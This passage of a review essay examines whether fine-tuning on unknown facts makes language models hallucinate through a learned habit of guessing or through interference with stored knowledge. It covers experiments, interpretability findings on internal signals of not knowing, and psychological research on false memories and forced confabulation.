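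Supporters of the pretraining view can answer that the guess comes from pretraining and that fine-tuning only determines whether the model learns to withhold it. But neither pretraining nor scoring explains why PaLM 2-S, once fine-tuned, got questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. A bound on errors about arbitrary facts missing from the training text doesn't apply to an answer the base model gave correctly every time.

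## Whether habit or damage explains the errors

The evidence for damage comes mostly from questions that a model used to answer correctly, while the evidence for habit comes mostly from questions it could never answer. Among the studies of damage, Kaplan and colleagues counted only wrong answers to questions the model got right before fine-tuning, and Dang and colleagues tested their models mainly on people they had already taught the models about. Among the studies of habit, Kang and colleagues examined how a model responds as questions become unfamiliar, and Becker and colleagues counted refusals.

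Tests for forgetting don't detect made-up answers about unfamiliar subjects, and vice versa. For example, a model that still places Milan in Italy but makes up a country for every unfamiliar village would get a perfect score on a test for forgetting. Both explanations could be right, each for the error its supporters measured.

### What each account predicts

The habit account has a narrow and a broad version. In the narrow version, which follows from Kang and colleagues' derivation, a model learns to guess when it has no stored answer but still uses the answers it has. In the broad version, which Kaplan and colleagues tested, practice at answering without knowledge makes a model rely less on its knowledge in general, so it should start to get familiar questions wrong too.

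If the damage account is right, training should also affect answers to unfamiliar questions, though they did not test this. In their formula, learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the answer scores for any other place in proportion to the overlap between the two places' keys, whether or not the model has stored a fact about that other place. Suppose "I don't know" is one of the possible answers, and for Bergadena the model gives it a probability of 50% and gives Greece 10%. With the same simplifications as before, one training step raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 0.9 and lowers the score of "I don't know" by 0.5. For an unfamiliar village whose key overlaps Bergadena's by 0.7, the changes are 0.63 and 0.35, which multiplies the odds of "Greece" against "I don't know" by about 2.7. With an overlap of 0.1, the odds rise by only 15%.

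Over a balanced training set, the pushes towards different countries largely cancel out, but every example pushes the model away from "I don't know". Interference could therefore stop the model from saying it doesn't know long before it causes much forgetting, just as a habit would. Unlike a habit, however, interference should mostly affect names that resemble the new ones.

| | Habit | Damage |
|---|---|---|
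| Questions the model used to answer | Few new errors (narrow version) or many (broad version) | Many new errors, mostly where old and new names are alike |
| Questions it could never answer | Invented answers replace abstentions | The same, but mainly for names like the new ones |
| Early training | Abstentions disappear | Abstentions may disappear, with little forgetting yet |
| Late training | Little further change | Forgetting grows as the model memorises new facts |
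| New facts about random identifiers | As much invention as with realistic names, and in the broad version as much forgetting | Almost no forgetting, and little invention about realistic names |

The results on timing fit a mixture of habit and damage. Llama-3.1 stopped refusing after ten examples, while PaLM 2-S forgot facts only as it memorised new ones. When Kaplan et al. fine-tuned a model on the Alpaca instruction data, it did better on known facts after three epochs than before fine-tuning, then lost more than that gain in the fourth. But forgetting isn't always late, since Ye et al. and Dang et al. found heavy losses after a single epoch.

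### The identifier test

Kaplan and colleagues' test with random identifiers is the best attempt so far to distinguish the habit account from the damage account. Codes gave the model the same practice at answering without knowledge as realistic names did, yet a million codes caused only about a tenth as much forgetting. This is strong evidence against the broad version of the habit account.

It doesn't test the narrow version, because all the scored questions were about real places the model had known. After training on a million codes, the model might have named a country for any hamlet at all without changing its score. The Alpaca experiment has the same gap. The team prepared 1,000 held-out factual questions but reported accuracy only for the 229 that the base model could reliably answer.

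Adding unfamiliar places to the test would not fill this gap by itself. The team started from base models and trained them only on answers. Such a model probably answers almost everything once it has learned the format, as PaLM 2-S did, so the rate at which it makes up answers can't rise much.

Zucchet and colleagues observed both errors in the same networks, but at different stages. They measured false confidence about unfamiliar people during initial training, and forgetting of learned facts after fine-tuning began. The training biographies also always stated a birthplace or an employer, so the networks never learned to abstain.

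Zucchet and colleagues' results do count against one way a habit might cause forgetting. Dang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on people it didn't know reduced its attention to names, which could be a learned tendency to ignore them. In Zucchet and colleagues' networks, attention stayed very stable while recall of people learned earlier collapsed. The team reproduced the main pattern in a toy network with no attention layers, and found no such collapse when they fine-tuned on people the network already knew. So forgetting doesn't require a loss of attention to names, though that loss may add to the harm in some settings. Only Dang and colleagues saw attention change, possibly because their models had to learn to answer questions, whereas Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned on the same kind of biography as before.

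### Imitating stronger models

Fine-tuning answers usually contain several claims, unlike entries in a list of places and countries, and the model also learns to copy their tone, length and structure. Many developers take such answers from a stronger model, the practice Schulman warned about.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of it in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models for one epoch on a broad collection of ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. They trained other copies on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual knowledge. The table gives scores on Natural Questions.

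| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT answers | 10 | 15 |
| Short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The models trained on the broad collection came much closer to ChatGPT in tone than in score. GPT-4, acting as judge, found an authoritative tone in 57% of the original LLaMA's outputs. After the most training, this rose to 98%, the same as for ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

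People often cite this study in support of the habit account, and Gudibande and colleagues repeat Schulman's advice against teaching a model new facts in fine-tuning. But we can't tell from the scores which kind of error became more common. The test gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong form, so a model that had learned to chat could lose points without forgetting or inventing anything. The team suspected such a conflict between conversational training and the test. The results of training on short factual answers also fit poorly with a simple version of Schulman's warning. A model that scored 17 probably didn't know many of those answers, yet training on them raised its score. Learning the format may explain the gain, and a single epoch may have been too short for the harm to appear, as with PaLM 2-S at early stopping.

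In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) examined models' individual false statements. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA, a set of about 1,000 long, expert answers, and trained a second model on versions of those answers that GPT-4 had shortened. When asked what Einstein did after general relativity, the first model listed invented papers, including one on the quantum theory of the zinc atom, while the second briefly described his later work. Four human experts compared the two models' responses.

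| Experts' judgement | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both accurate, and the long-answer model better for its detail | 11.5% |
| Both accurate but with different information | 16.5% |
| Both completely inaccurate | 21.5% |
| Only the long-answer model invented facts, while extending its answer | 32.5% |
| Only the long-answer model got the core facts wrong | 18% |

The categories are lopsided, since none covers cases where only the short-answer model invented something. Even so, the 32.5% look like the result of habit, with the model giving what it knew and then continuing until it reached the length it had learned. Other explanations also fit, because an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, and shortening the training answers removed some facts that were new to the model and could have caused damage.

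The same study found signs of interference. After fine-tuning on another instruction dataset, a model gave "Hooptown U.S.A." as the longest word in English, although Ghosh and colleagues report that the base model had known the right answer. The phrase appeared in the training data as a nickname for Spokane. Human evaluators traced 87% of 1,000 false phrases from fully fine-tuned models to training examples about similar concepts. The rate was only 13.9% for models trained with LoRA, so the evaluators weren't simply finding a match for every phrase, although someone who searches thousands of examples may find a plausible source for almost anything.

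LoRA changed the models' word choices mainly at the start of each sentence and left most of the content as the base model would have written it. But it doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. When Kaplan and colleagues used it to teach a model nearly all of the unknown facts in their experiment, the model forgot almost as much as it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

More recent work on distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, shows that false claims can increase even while final answers improve. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on explanations that DeepSeek-V3.2 had written for medical exam questions. When they took the most common of 64 sampled answers to each test question, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.1%. But the share of reasoning steps in which a judge model found a factual error rose from 30.6%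 to 50.3%, although the teacher's own rate was only 17.3%. Two clinicians who checked 450 steps without knowing their source each found an increase of about 13 percentage points. The increase also appeared among explanations that ended in the right answer, so a developer who keeps only those for further training would keep many of the errors.

The student also learned to imitate self-correction without getting better at it. Steps in which it revised an earlier claim rose from 6.8% to 8.2% of the total, but these steps contained more errors than before.

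Both accounts can explain much of this. A strong teacher states many facts that the student lacks, so the student gets more practice at making unsupported claims and has more new facts to store. Consistent with this, a weaker teacher raised the error rate to only 41.1%, and larger students, which presumably knew more of the teacher's facts, were harmed less. The result for Mistral-7B is harder to explain. The model began with much lower accuracy than Qwen and must have lacked more of the teacher's facts, yet its error rate fell from 56.5% to 49.1%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the training gave this weaker model basic competence at the task, which may have hidden any harm.

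They did not sort the false claims by what each student knew beforehand. Asking the base model about each claim several times, as Becker and colleagues did for OpenAssistant, would show how many were forgotten facts and how many were inventions. Without that step, it is easy to mistake one kind of error for the other. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students had solved before distillation and failed afterwards. It attributes many of the failures to missing knowledge combined with overconfidence copied from the teacher. But a student that got a question right by majority vote before distillation probably had the knowledge it needed.

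Training a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities instead of its finished text may reduce some errors. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) reports that this made student models' summaries more faithful to the source text in most cases. Because those summaries draw on a supplied text, the result is only weak evidence about facts a model must recall.

### New names in a specialist field

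Companies often fine-tune a model on their own documents, which are full of names it has never seen. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,260 questions and answers about Lamini, a software library. They picked out 39 function and parameter names, 23 that reveal their purpose, such as "add_data", and 16 that don't, such as "test_cache". They put the names through a series of tests, and only names that passed one test went on to the next.

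| Test | Revealing names that passed (of 23) | Other names that passed (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what it does | 20 | 3 |
| Name it when given a task | 9 | 0 |
| Pick it from five similar names | 1 | 0 |

The study's most striking result is that the model retrieved 0% of the new items with uncommon names, but this is based on three names, because the other 13 had already failed the first test. In a separate recall test, the model correctly answered about 76% of 38 questions that each combined two others, but these questions closely resembled the training data.

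The model seems to have guessed what many functions do from their names, much as someone might guess Poland for a village that sounds Polish. When Porwal and colleagues offered it five plausible names, it chose correctly once in nine tries, while random choice would give about two. But the study can't show that fine-tuning made the model guess more, because it includes no results from before fine-tuning. It mainly measures a failure to learn facts that were in the training data, not forgetting or fabrication about new subjects. It also doesn't show that unusual names can't be learned. Kaplan and colleagues' model memorised a million random codes, although with much more training.

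### An experiment that would separate the accounts

A better test would combine Kaplan and colleagues' control over names with Becker and colleagues' control over refusals. It would need four training sets, one for each combination of known or unknown answers and realistic or code-like names. No base model knows the location of an invented place named with a random code, so the experimenter would first have to teach it some of the invented places through further pretraining, as Dang and colleagues did with invented people. The model should also learn to abstain on about half of the unfamiliar questions, so that the rate at which it invents answers can rise or fall.

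The experimenter would then fine-tune a separate copy of this model on each set. All four sets would contain the same "I don't know" examples and the same number of direct answers of similar length. The table shows what should happen if habit causes invention and damage causes forgetting, and what should happen if overlap between names causes both.

| Training answers | Habit causes invention, damage causes forgetting | Overlap causes both |
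|---|---|---|
| Known places, realistic names | Neither error rises | Neither error rises |
| Known places, codes | Neither error rises | Neither error rises |
| Unknown places, realistic names | Both errors rise | Both errors rise |
| Unknown places, codes | Only invention rises | Neither error rises much |

The last row distinguishes the two explanations. If a model trained on unknown codes still places Milan in Italy but invents countries for unfamiliar villages, it has learned a habit that doesn't depend on similar names. The sets of known places are necessary because training on direct answers may discourage abstention even when the model knows those answers, as seems to have happened with Llama-3.1. If invented answers increase equally in all four rows, the cause is practice at answering directly, and removing unknown facts from the training data would not prevent the increase.

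For places the model located correctly before fine-tuning, the scoring should separate wrong answers from abstentions, since a model that abstains on Milan may still store the fact. For unfamiliar places, it should separate realistic names from new codes. A model might learn to guess only when it is given a code, and a combined score would make that look like a general habit. Tests after 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, and after each epoch, would show whether abstentions disappear before forgetting begins.

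The experiment would take little compute with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the size Kaplan and colleagues mainly used. A version with ordinary long answers would be harder to control, because answers about unfamiliar subjects tend to differ in length and detail from answers about familiar ones. Becker and colleagues had this problem even when they held the number of refusals constant.

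## Whether a model registers that it does not know

Counting refusals can show that fine-tuning made a model answer more often, but not whether the model still distinguishes the questions it can answer from the ones it can't. The remedy depends on whether it does. If a base model has a usable signal that it lacks a fact, fine-tuning on unknown answers trains it to answer despite that signal, and a developer may only need to retrain the model to say "I don't know" when the signal is present. If the base model has no such signal, the developer has to label which questions the model should decline, and the model could then learn only patterns in those labels, such as a topic or a turn of phrase.

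In Kang and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 learned to decline unfamiliar trivia questions it had never seen, so it must have used some cue to pick them out, but the experiment didn't identify the cue.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal inside Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked two base models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They dropped the rest.

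They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many features, only a few of them active at a time. If $x$ is the state at one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j d_j + b,$$

where $d_j$ is the direction that represents feature $j$, $a_j$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. For each feature, the team compared how often it was active on the last token of unknown and known names:

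$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}.$$

A feature active on every unknown name and no known one would score 1. The team ranked features by their lowest score across the four kinds of name, to find features that worked for all four. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, one feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", and another was active on the real versions of these names.

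The team tested whether these features affect behaviour in the chat version of the model, which Google had fine-tuned to decline some questions. They added a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's internal state and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. Amplifying the unknown-name feature made the 2B model refuse almost all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Amplifying the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent an answer about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

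These interventions were about twice the size of the internal state, so they are better evidence of what the feature can do than of what it normally does. A second test gives better evidence of normal use. The team edited the weights so that no part of the model could write in the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat model. So the base model already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and fine-tuning seems to have linked refusal to that distinction. This is the best evidence that a model has an internal signal of not knowing that it could learn to override.

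The features also affect recall. Some attention heads retrieve facts about a named entity, and they attend less to unknown names. Amplifying the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to known names too. Dang and colleagues saw a similar drop in attention to known people after fine-tuning on unknown people, so the fine-tuned model may be processing known people more like unknown ones. Measuring the unknown-name feature before and after such training would test this.

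But a model can recognize a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. Qwen could identify "Dear Prudence" as a Beatles song but couldn't recognize it from its opening verse. Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature, in an earlier Gemma chat model, that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. Its AUROC was 0.73, which means it would rank a random wrong answer above a random right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same feature was active on news sentences about a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

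In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable substitute for its feed-forward layers, with 30 million features, and traced how features raised or lowered one another on a given prompt. They checked the result by suppressing groups of features in the real model. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, they found that Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default and that "known entity" circuits override the refusal, sometimes wrongly.

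This could explain some fabrications. A well-known scientist's name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even if the model has no record of the paper a user asks about. It also suggests that fine-tuning on unknown answers could do harm by weakening the default refusal or by making unfamiliar names register as familiar. How often the circuit misfires is unclear. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and they present their chosen cases as existence proofs.

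### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

An internal signal is useful only if it reaches the output. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues proposed two ways to test whether it does, and *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) still cites them as evidence of latent self-knowledge. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. P(IK) ("I know") estimates whether the model knows the answer.

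To decide which questions to decline, a model needs calibrated confidence that also discriminates, meaning that it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that always stated its average accuracy would be calibrated, but its confidence would be the same for every question.

*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether they could correctly answer each of a set of trivia questions, then compared the probabilities they gave to "yes" and "no" with their actual answers.

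| Model | Questions answered correctly | AUROC of the judgement | "Yes" on questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20% | 0.52 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 0.72 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 0.82 | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 0.67 | 81% |

The largest Qwen model discriminated well but was still overconfident, answering "yes" to most of the questions it got wrong. These models date from 2024. Qwen3-8B, released in 2025, was barely more accurate on the questions it was most confident about than on the full set.

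The leading 2025 models in Kalai and colleagues' penalty test were also overconfident, or at least tended not to abstain. Yet checking whether two answers agreed improved every model's net score, so the models' outputs contained information about accuracy that the models weren't using. Some newer models seem to use such information better. Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate would be hard to achieve without some way of identifying questions it can't answer, though the rate doesn't show how many questions it declines unnecessarily.

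Fu and colleagues also tested what the judgement depends on, using a version of Qwen2.5 7B that they had trained to judge better. On 1,149 questions where all 16 of the model's sampled answers were wrong, its average confidence was 0.41 when the wrong answers varied most and 0.81 when it nearly always gave the same one. In another test, they put a few words before the question. Confidence was 0.67 with related words and 0.18 with unrelated ones, though accuracy fell only from 48% to 42%. Related but false sentences raised confidence to 0.77 and slightly lowered accuracy.

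So the model's trained judgement of whether it knows an answer depends partly on how easily it retrieves related material, as people's feeling of knowing does. A model makes a similar error when a familiar name stops it from refusing a question it can't answer.

The judgement also improves as the model works. On 440 mathematics problems, its AUROC was 0.60 from the question alone and 0.91 after the model had written its full solution. Short factual answers don't include enough working for this to happen. The improvement need not come from information that only the model can access. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a classifier reading a model's internal states early in its response predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.76. A separate language model that saw only the visible text did as well, at 0.77.

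### Facts a model stores but cannot produce

Even a perfect signal that an answer will be wrong doesn't mean the fact is missing, as the Volvo bus showed. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge by ranking. A model's knowledge of a fact is

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer}}.$$

They calculated this once with scores from the model's output probabilities and once with their classifier's scores from its internal states. Measured knowledge was 40% higher on average with the internal scores, ranging from 14% higher in Llama 3 8B to 57% in Gemma 2 9B. Choosing the answer that the classifier scored highest out of 1,000 samples improved accuracy by 12% relative to the model's first choice. Accuracy would have improved by another 40% if the samples had included every correct answer that the classifier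 would have picked.

Calderon and colleagues found that a fact's obscurity affects whether a model can recall it much more than whether the model has stored it. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's performance on facts from the most visited fifth and the least visited fifth of the study's Wikipedia pages.

| | Most visited | Least visited |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model could supply after the original passage | 99.5% | 94.5% |
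| Share of those it recalled without the passage or reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |

The passage might help a model guess, although the team chose facts that were hard to guess from it. A better reason to trust the test is that models using reasoning recovered only 5–20% of the facts it classed as not stored, and a far larger share of those it classed as stored.

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact that needs no working out, and some of the benefit comes from extra computation alone. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on a version of SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

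Recalling related facts also helps. Without reasoning, Gemini named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal. It answered correctly when the researchers gave it the related facts from its own reasoning, including the names of the first nine kings but not the tenth.

Invented facts in a model's reasoning can make its final answer less accurate. On the SimpleQA questions, the final answer was right 41% of the time when all the facts in the reasoning were true and 26% when at least one was false. Models make both kinds of error more often on hard questions, but a smaller difference remained between attempts at the same question. If fine-tuning on unknown facts makes a model invent more while reasoning, it could also cause errors about facts the model still stores.

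These studies suggest that fine-tuning may not have erased the facts that Kaplan and colleagues' models began to get wrong. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can improve a model's access to stored facts, so other training could presumably make it worse.

But none of these studies tested the same model before and after fine-tuning on unknown facts. The direct evidence for blocked access still comes from Palit and colleagues and from Dang and colleagues, who recovered seemingly lost facts without teaching them again. Calderon and colleagues' passage test could settle whether Kaplan and colleagues' models lost facts or only lost access to them. If a model that now places Milan in Greece can still correctly complete an article about Milan, it hasn't lost the fact.

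### The signal after fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly testing whether fine-tuning damages the signal or only its link to the answer. After the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, the model declined fewer unanswerable questions. However, simple classifiers, known as probes, that had been trained on the original model's internal states to tell answerable from unanswerable questions still worked well on the fine-tuned model. A further 60 training steps on examples that included "I don't know" restored much of the lost behaviour. The team concludes that the fine-tuned model still recognises the limits of its knowledge but has lost the ability to express this.

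However, the probes were tested on questions with false premises, which a model may spot because it knows the subject well. Probes can also pick up on wording. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that on SelfAware, another set of answerable and unanswerable questions, a classifier using only the words of the question reached an AUROC of 0.87. Probes of internal states reached 0.97–0.99, but only 0.64–0.76 when trained on one set of questions and tested on another with different wording.

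The quick recovery is also ambiguous, because a model can score well by refusing too much. One of the tests asks about real and invented concepts. If $r$ is the share of questions about invented concepts that the model refuses, $f$ is the share about real ones, and the test has equal numbers of each, then the F1 score that Shi and colleagues report is

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + f}.$$

They also report the difference $r - f$, so both refusal rates can be worked out.

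| Llama-3.1 after fine-tuning on HotpotQA | F1 | $r - f$ | Implied refusals, invented concepts | Implied refusals, real concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 35.5% | 13.8 points | 24% | 10% |
| Full retraining with "I don't know" examples | 68.3% | 8.9 points | 98% | 89% |
| Selected neurons restored | 71.9% | 35.8 points | 82% | 46% |

Full retraining nearly doubled the F1 score, but mostly by making the model refuse almost everything. The team's own method, which restored selected neurons to roughly their earlier values, made refusals much more selective. This is better evidence that the link can be recovered, though undoing part of the fine-tuning could also repair a damaged signal.

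Fu and colleagues measured how fine-tuning affects a model's reports of whether it can answer a question. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 TriviaQA questions, of which it could already answer 68%. On new questions, its accuracy fell from 67% to 55%, and the AUROC of its yes-or-no judgement of whether it could answer fell from 0.69 to 0.52. After fine-tuning, that judgement was yes for almost every question. In three reruns the AUROC fell less, to an average of 0.63. A method that corrected only the wrong words in the model's own answers preserved its accuracy, but the AUROC still fell to 0.60, so a general loss of knowledge doesn't fully explain the fall.

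Another of their experiments suggests that much of the signal remains. After one round of the gentler training, they trained an add-on to predict whether the model could answer, then froze the add-on while the model learned more facts.

| Rounds of new facts | AUROC of the frozen add-on | "Yes" on questions the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 46% |
| 2 | 0.78 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 75% |

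The add-on became only slightly worse at ranking questions, but its answers shifted heavily towards "yes". A developer could correct much of that shift by requiring more confidence before the model answers.

After models had learned new facts, training them directly to judge whether they could answer a question raised the AUROC above its original level in all seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in the main comparison. Llama 2's judgements stayed at chance. Yet Kang and colleagues had taught Llama 2 7B to decline unfamiliar questions from the same dataset, so when one method fails to detect a signal that a model doesn't know an answer, that doesn't show the model has no such signal.

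Results from Becker and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can change more than the threshold for refusing. On two tests of unanswerable questions, models trained on answers in which at least half the claims were unknown refused about as many of those questions as the comparison models did, but a larger share of their refusals were mistaken. If the models had only become more reluctant to refuse, they would have refused less often, and the share of mistaken refusals would not have risen. Either the model's signal that it does not know had become noisier, or refusal depended on that signal less.

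Nobody seems to have tested whether fine-tuning on unknown answers damages a model's internal features for not knowing, or only the link between those features and refusal. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on known answers and another on unknown ones, then measure both refusals and the internal features for unfamiliar names and missing facts. The test questions would need matching wording, so that a probe couldn't succeed by reading the question alone. If the features still separated known from unknown after refusals had disappeared, fine-tuning would have damaged only their link to refusal.

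## What happens when people answer beyond their memory

People who answer from memory also have to judge whether they know. A witness asked about a thief's hat must decide whether she remembers the hat that comes to mind or has just imagined it, and she can get this wrong without meaning to deceive. Psychologists have studied such errors in healthy people by making them answer questions about things they never saw. They have also studied them in patients with brain damage, who report false memories without being pressed to answer.

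### Memories without labels

Source monitoring means judging where a memory came from, such as whether the person saw something, heard about it, dreamed it or only thought of it. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a framework for how people make this judgement, and much of the later research on false memory builds on it.

Its central claim is that a memory doesn't record where it came from, so people have to infer the origin from what the memory contains. In an encyclopedia entry with the same title, Johnson and Mitchell describe the main clues. Memories of things people saw usually have more perceptual detail and a clearer time and place than memories of things they imagined, which usually have more traces of mental effort, such as the work of forming an image. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers how a news story sounded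 but has no pictures of it, and who may conclude that it was on the radio and not on television.

Most of these judgements are quick. Someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party will normally just believe it. A slower check might show that Frank was out of town that weekend, but people tend to make one only when a mistake would have serious consequences.

The inference can go wrong because memories from different sources overlap. Suppose a witness later recalls 80 details that she saw and 20 that she only imagined, and that a vivid picture comes with 70% of the first kind and 20% of the second. The chance that she really saw a vividly remembered detail is then

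$$\frac{0.7 \times 80}{0.7 \times 80 + 0.2 \times 20} = \frac{56}{60} \approx 93\%.$$

If she trusts every vivid memory, she makes four mistakes. But if she goes over the imagined details until 60% of them are vivid, she makes 12 mistakes using the same rule. Johnson and Mitchell likewise say, more generally, that correct and mistaken attributions come from one process.

Ordinary thoughts and inferences can become false memories. People who hear "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" may later remember hearing "needle", presumably because they thought of it while listening. After hearing that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor, people often remember hearing that he broke it. False memories can also come from other people's accounts. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* (Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical experiment in which people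 watch a burglar steal money and then read that he stole jewellery. Some later report seeing him steal jewellery.

People also use plausibility as evidence. According to *Source memory for advertisements*, they may decide that they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. This is a sensible way to guess, but it fails when the paper prints something that doesn't fit. In a 1981 experiment, people who had waited briefly in an office later remembered seeing books, although there were none, and forgot a skull that had been in the room.

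A false memory can contain real perceptual detail. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory* (Mitchell and MacPherson, 2017) discusses context borrowing, in which features of an event that happened attach themselves to a related one that didn't. A witness who invents a hat for a man she saw already has real memories of his face, the street and the light to attach to it. One of the brain-imaging studies reviewed in the paper found similar activity in the parahippocampal cortex, a region involved in remembering surroundings, for true and false memories of where something had been. Another found more activity in the hippocampus when people named the right source. So the brain may hold some information that distinguishes true memories from false ones, but the person remembering can't necessarily use it.

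Source monitoring is one of several explanations for false memories. In fuzzy-trace theory, people store the gist of an event separately from its exact details, and they rely on the gist once the details have faded. In associative-activation theory, thinking of one thing activates related things, which people then mistake for part of the event. Both theories explain why people falsely remember "needle" at least as well as source monitoring does. They explain less well how someone can knowingly make something up and later remember it as real, because that person once knew exactly where the item came from.

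### Making witnesses answer

Ackil and Zaragoza created this situation in 1998, in the first forced-confabulation experiment. *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) describes their procedure, which later studies have mostly followed. Children aged six to ten and college students watched nine minutes of the film *Looking for Miracles*, which included a birthday celebration, a boat trip and a fight. An interviewer then asked them questions about it, some of which had no true answer because they concerned things that clearly weren't in the film. One group had to answer every question, guessing when in doubt, while the other was told to answer only when certain.

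After a delay, everyone took a source test. For each detail, they said whether they remembered seeing it in the film and whether they remembered talking about it in the interview. People who had been through the forced interview claimed to have seen some of the things they had made up. The effect was much smaller in the students than in the children.

In *Interviewing Witnesses* (2001), Zaragoza and colleagues then looked at what the interviewer says after an invented answer. They forced adults to invent details about a video. The interviewer confirmed some of the inventions, with remarks such as "That's right", and responded to others with a neutral "O.K." A week later, the participants took a memory test on the video.

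Riesthuis and colleagues report that participants accepted more of their own inventions than of false details that were new to them, even though they had known during the interview that they were making these answers up. They accepted still more when the interviewer had confirmed the answer. Confirmation also made them more confident in the false memories and more likely to mention them unprompted one or two months later. In a later study by Hanba and Zaragoza, confirmation made people repeat the same invention more often, produce it faster and express fewer doubts.

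These inventions were all single details. In 2008, Chrobak and Zaragoza tested whether people would come to believe in a whole invented event. Their participants watched a scene in which a camp counsellor stands up to make an announcement, loses her balance and falls, knocking food off a table, and is scolded by the camp leader. The interviewer falsely told some of them that a prank had caused the fall, and made them say what the prank was, who played it and how. These participants resisted vehemently but did produce stories.

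After a week, the stories had had little effect. Before the memory test, the researchers warned some participants that the interview had included questions about things that never happened. Those participants were no more likely to accept their invented event than people who hadn't had to invent one. After eight weeks, participants freely reported their inventions nearly half the time, even when they had received the warning, and even when they had correctly rejected the same event at the one-week test.

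The test had also changed, from recognising events on a list to recalling them freely, so the delay wasn't the only difference. But people get fewer hints in free recall, so it's hard to see why the change of test alone would make them report more false events. In 2013, Chrobak and Zaragoza found similar effects after six weeks with both kinds of test.

The delay has two compatible explanations. The first is that the clues to a memory's origin fade. Participants could presumably still recall struggling to think of a prank after one week, but by eight weeks remembered only the prank. The second is Chrobak and Zaragoza's explanatory role hypothesis, which holds that people are more likely to absorb an invention into their memory of an event when it explains something they saw. The film didn't show why the counsellor fell, and a prank would explain it. This hypothesis suggests that the most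 useful inventions are the hardest to get rid of, and it resembles the idea that people use plausibility as evidence.

### Twelve studies combined

Riesthuis and colleagues searched for every forced-confabulation study since 1998. They found 19 and could get usable figures from 12, with 1,387 participants and 25 separate results. They put all the results on a common scale, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages in units of the spread between individuals:

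$$g = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

Here $M_1$ is the average number of false memories after forced confabulation, and $M_2$ is the average in the comparison condition. The overall effect was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 1.00. A person picked at random from the forced condition would have about a two-in-three chance of reporting more false memories than a person picked at random from the comparison condition.

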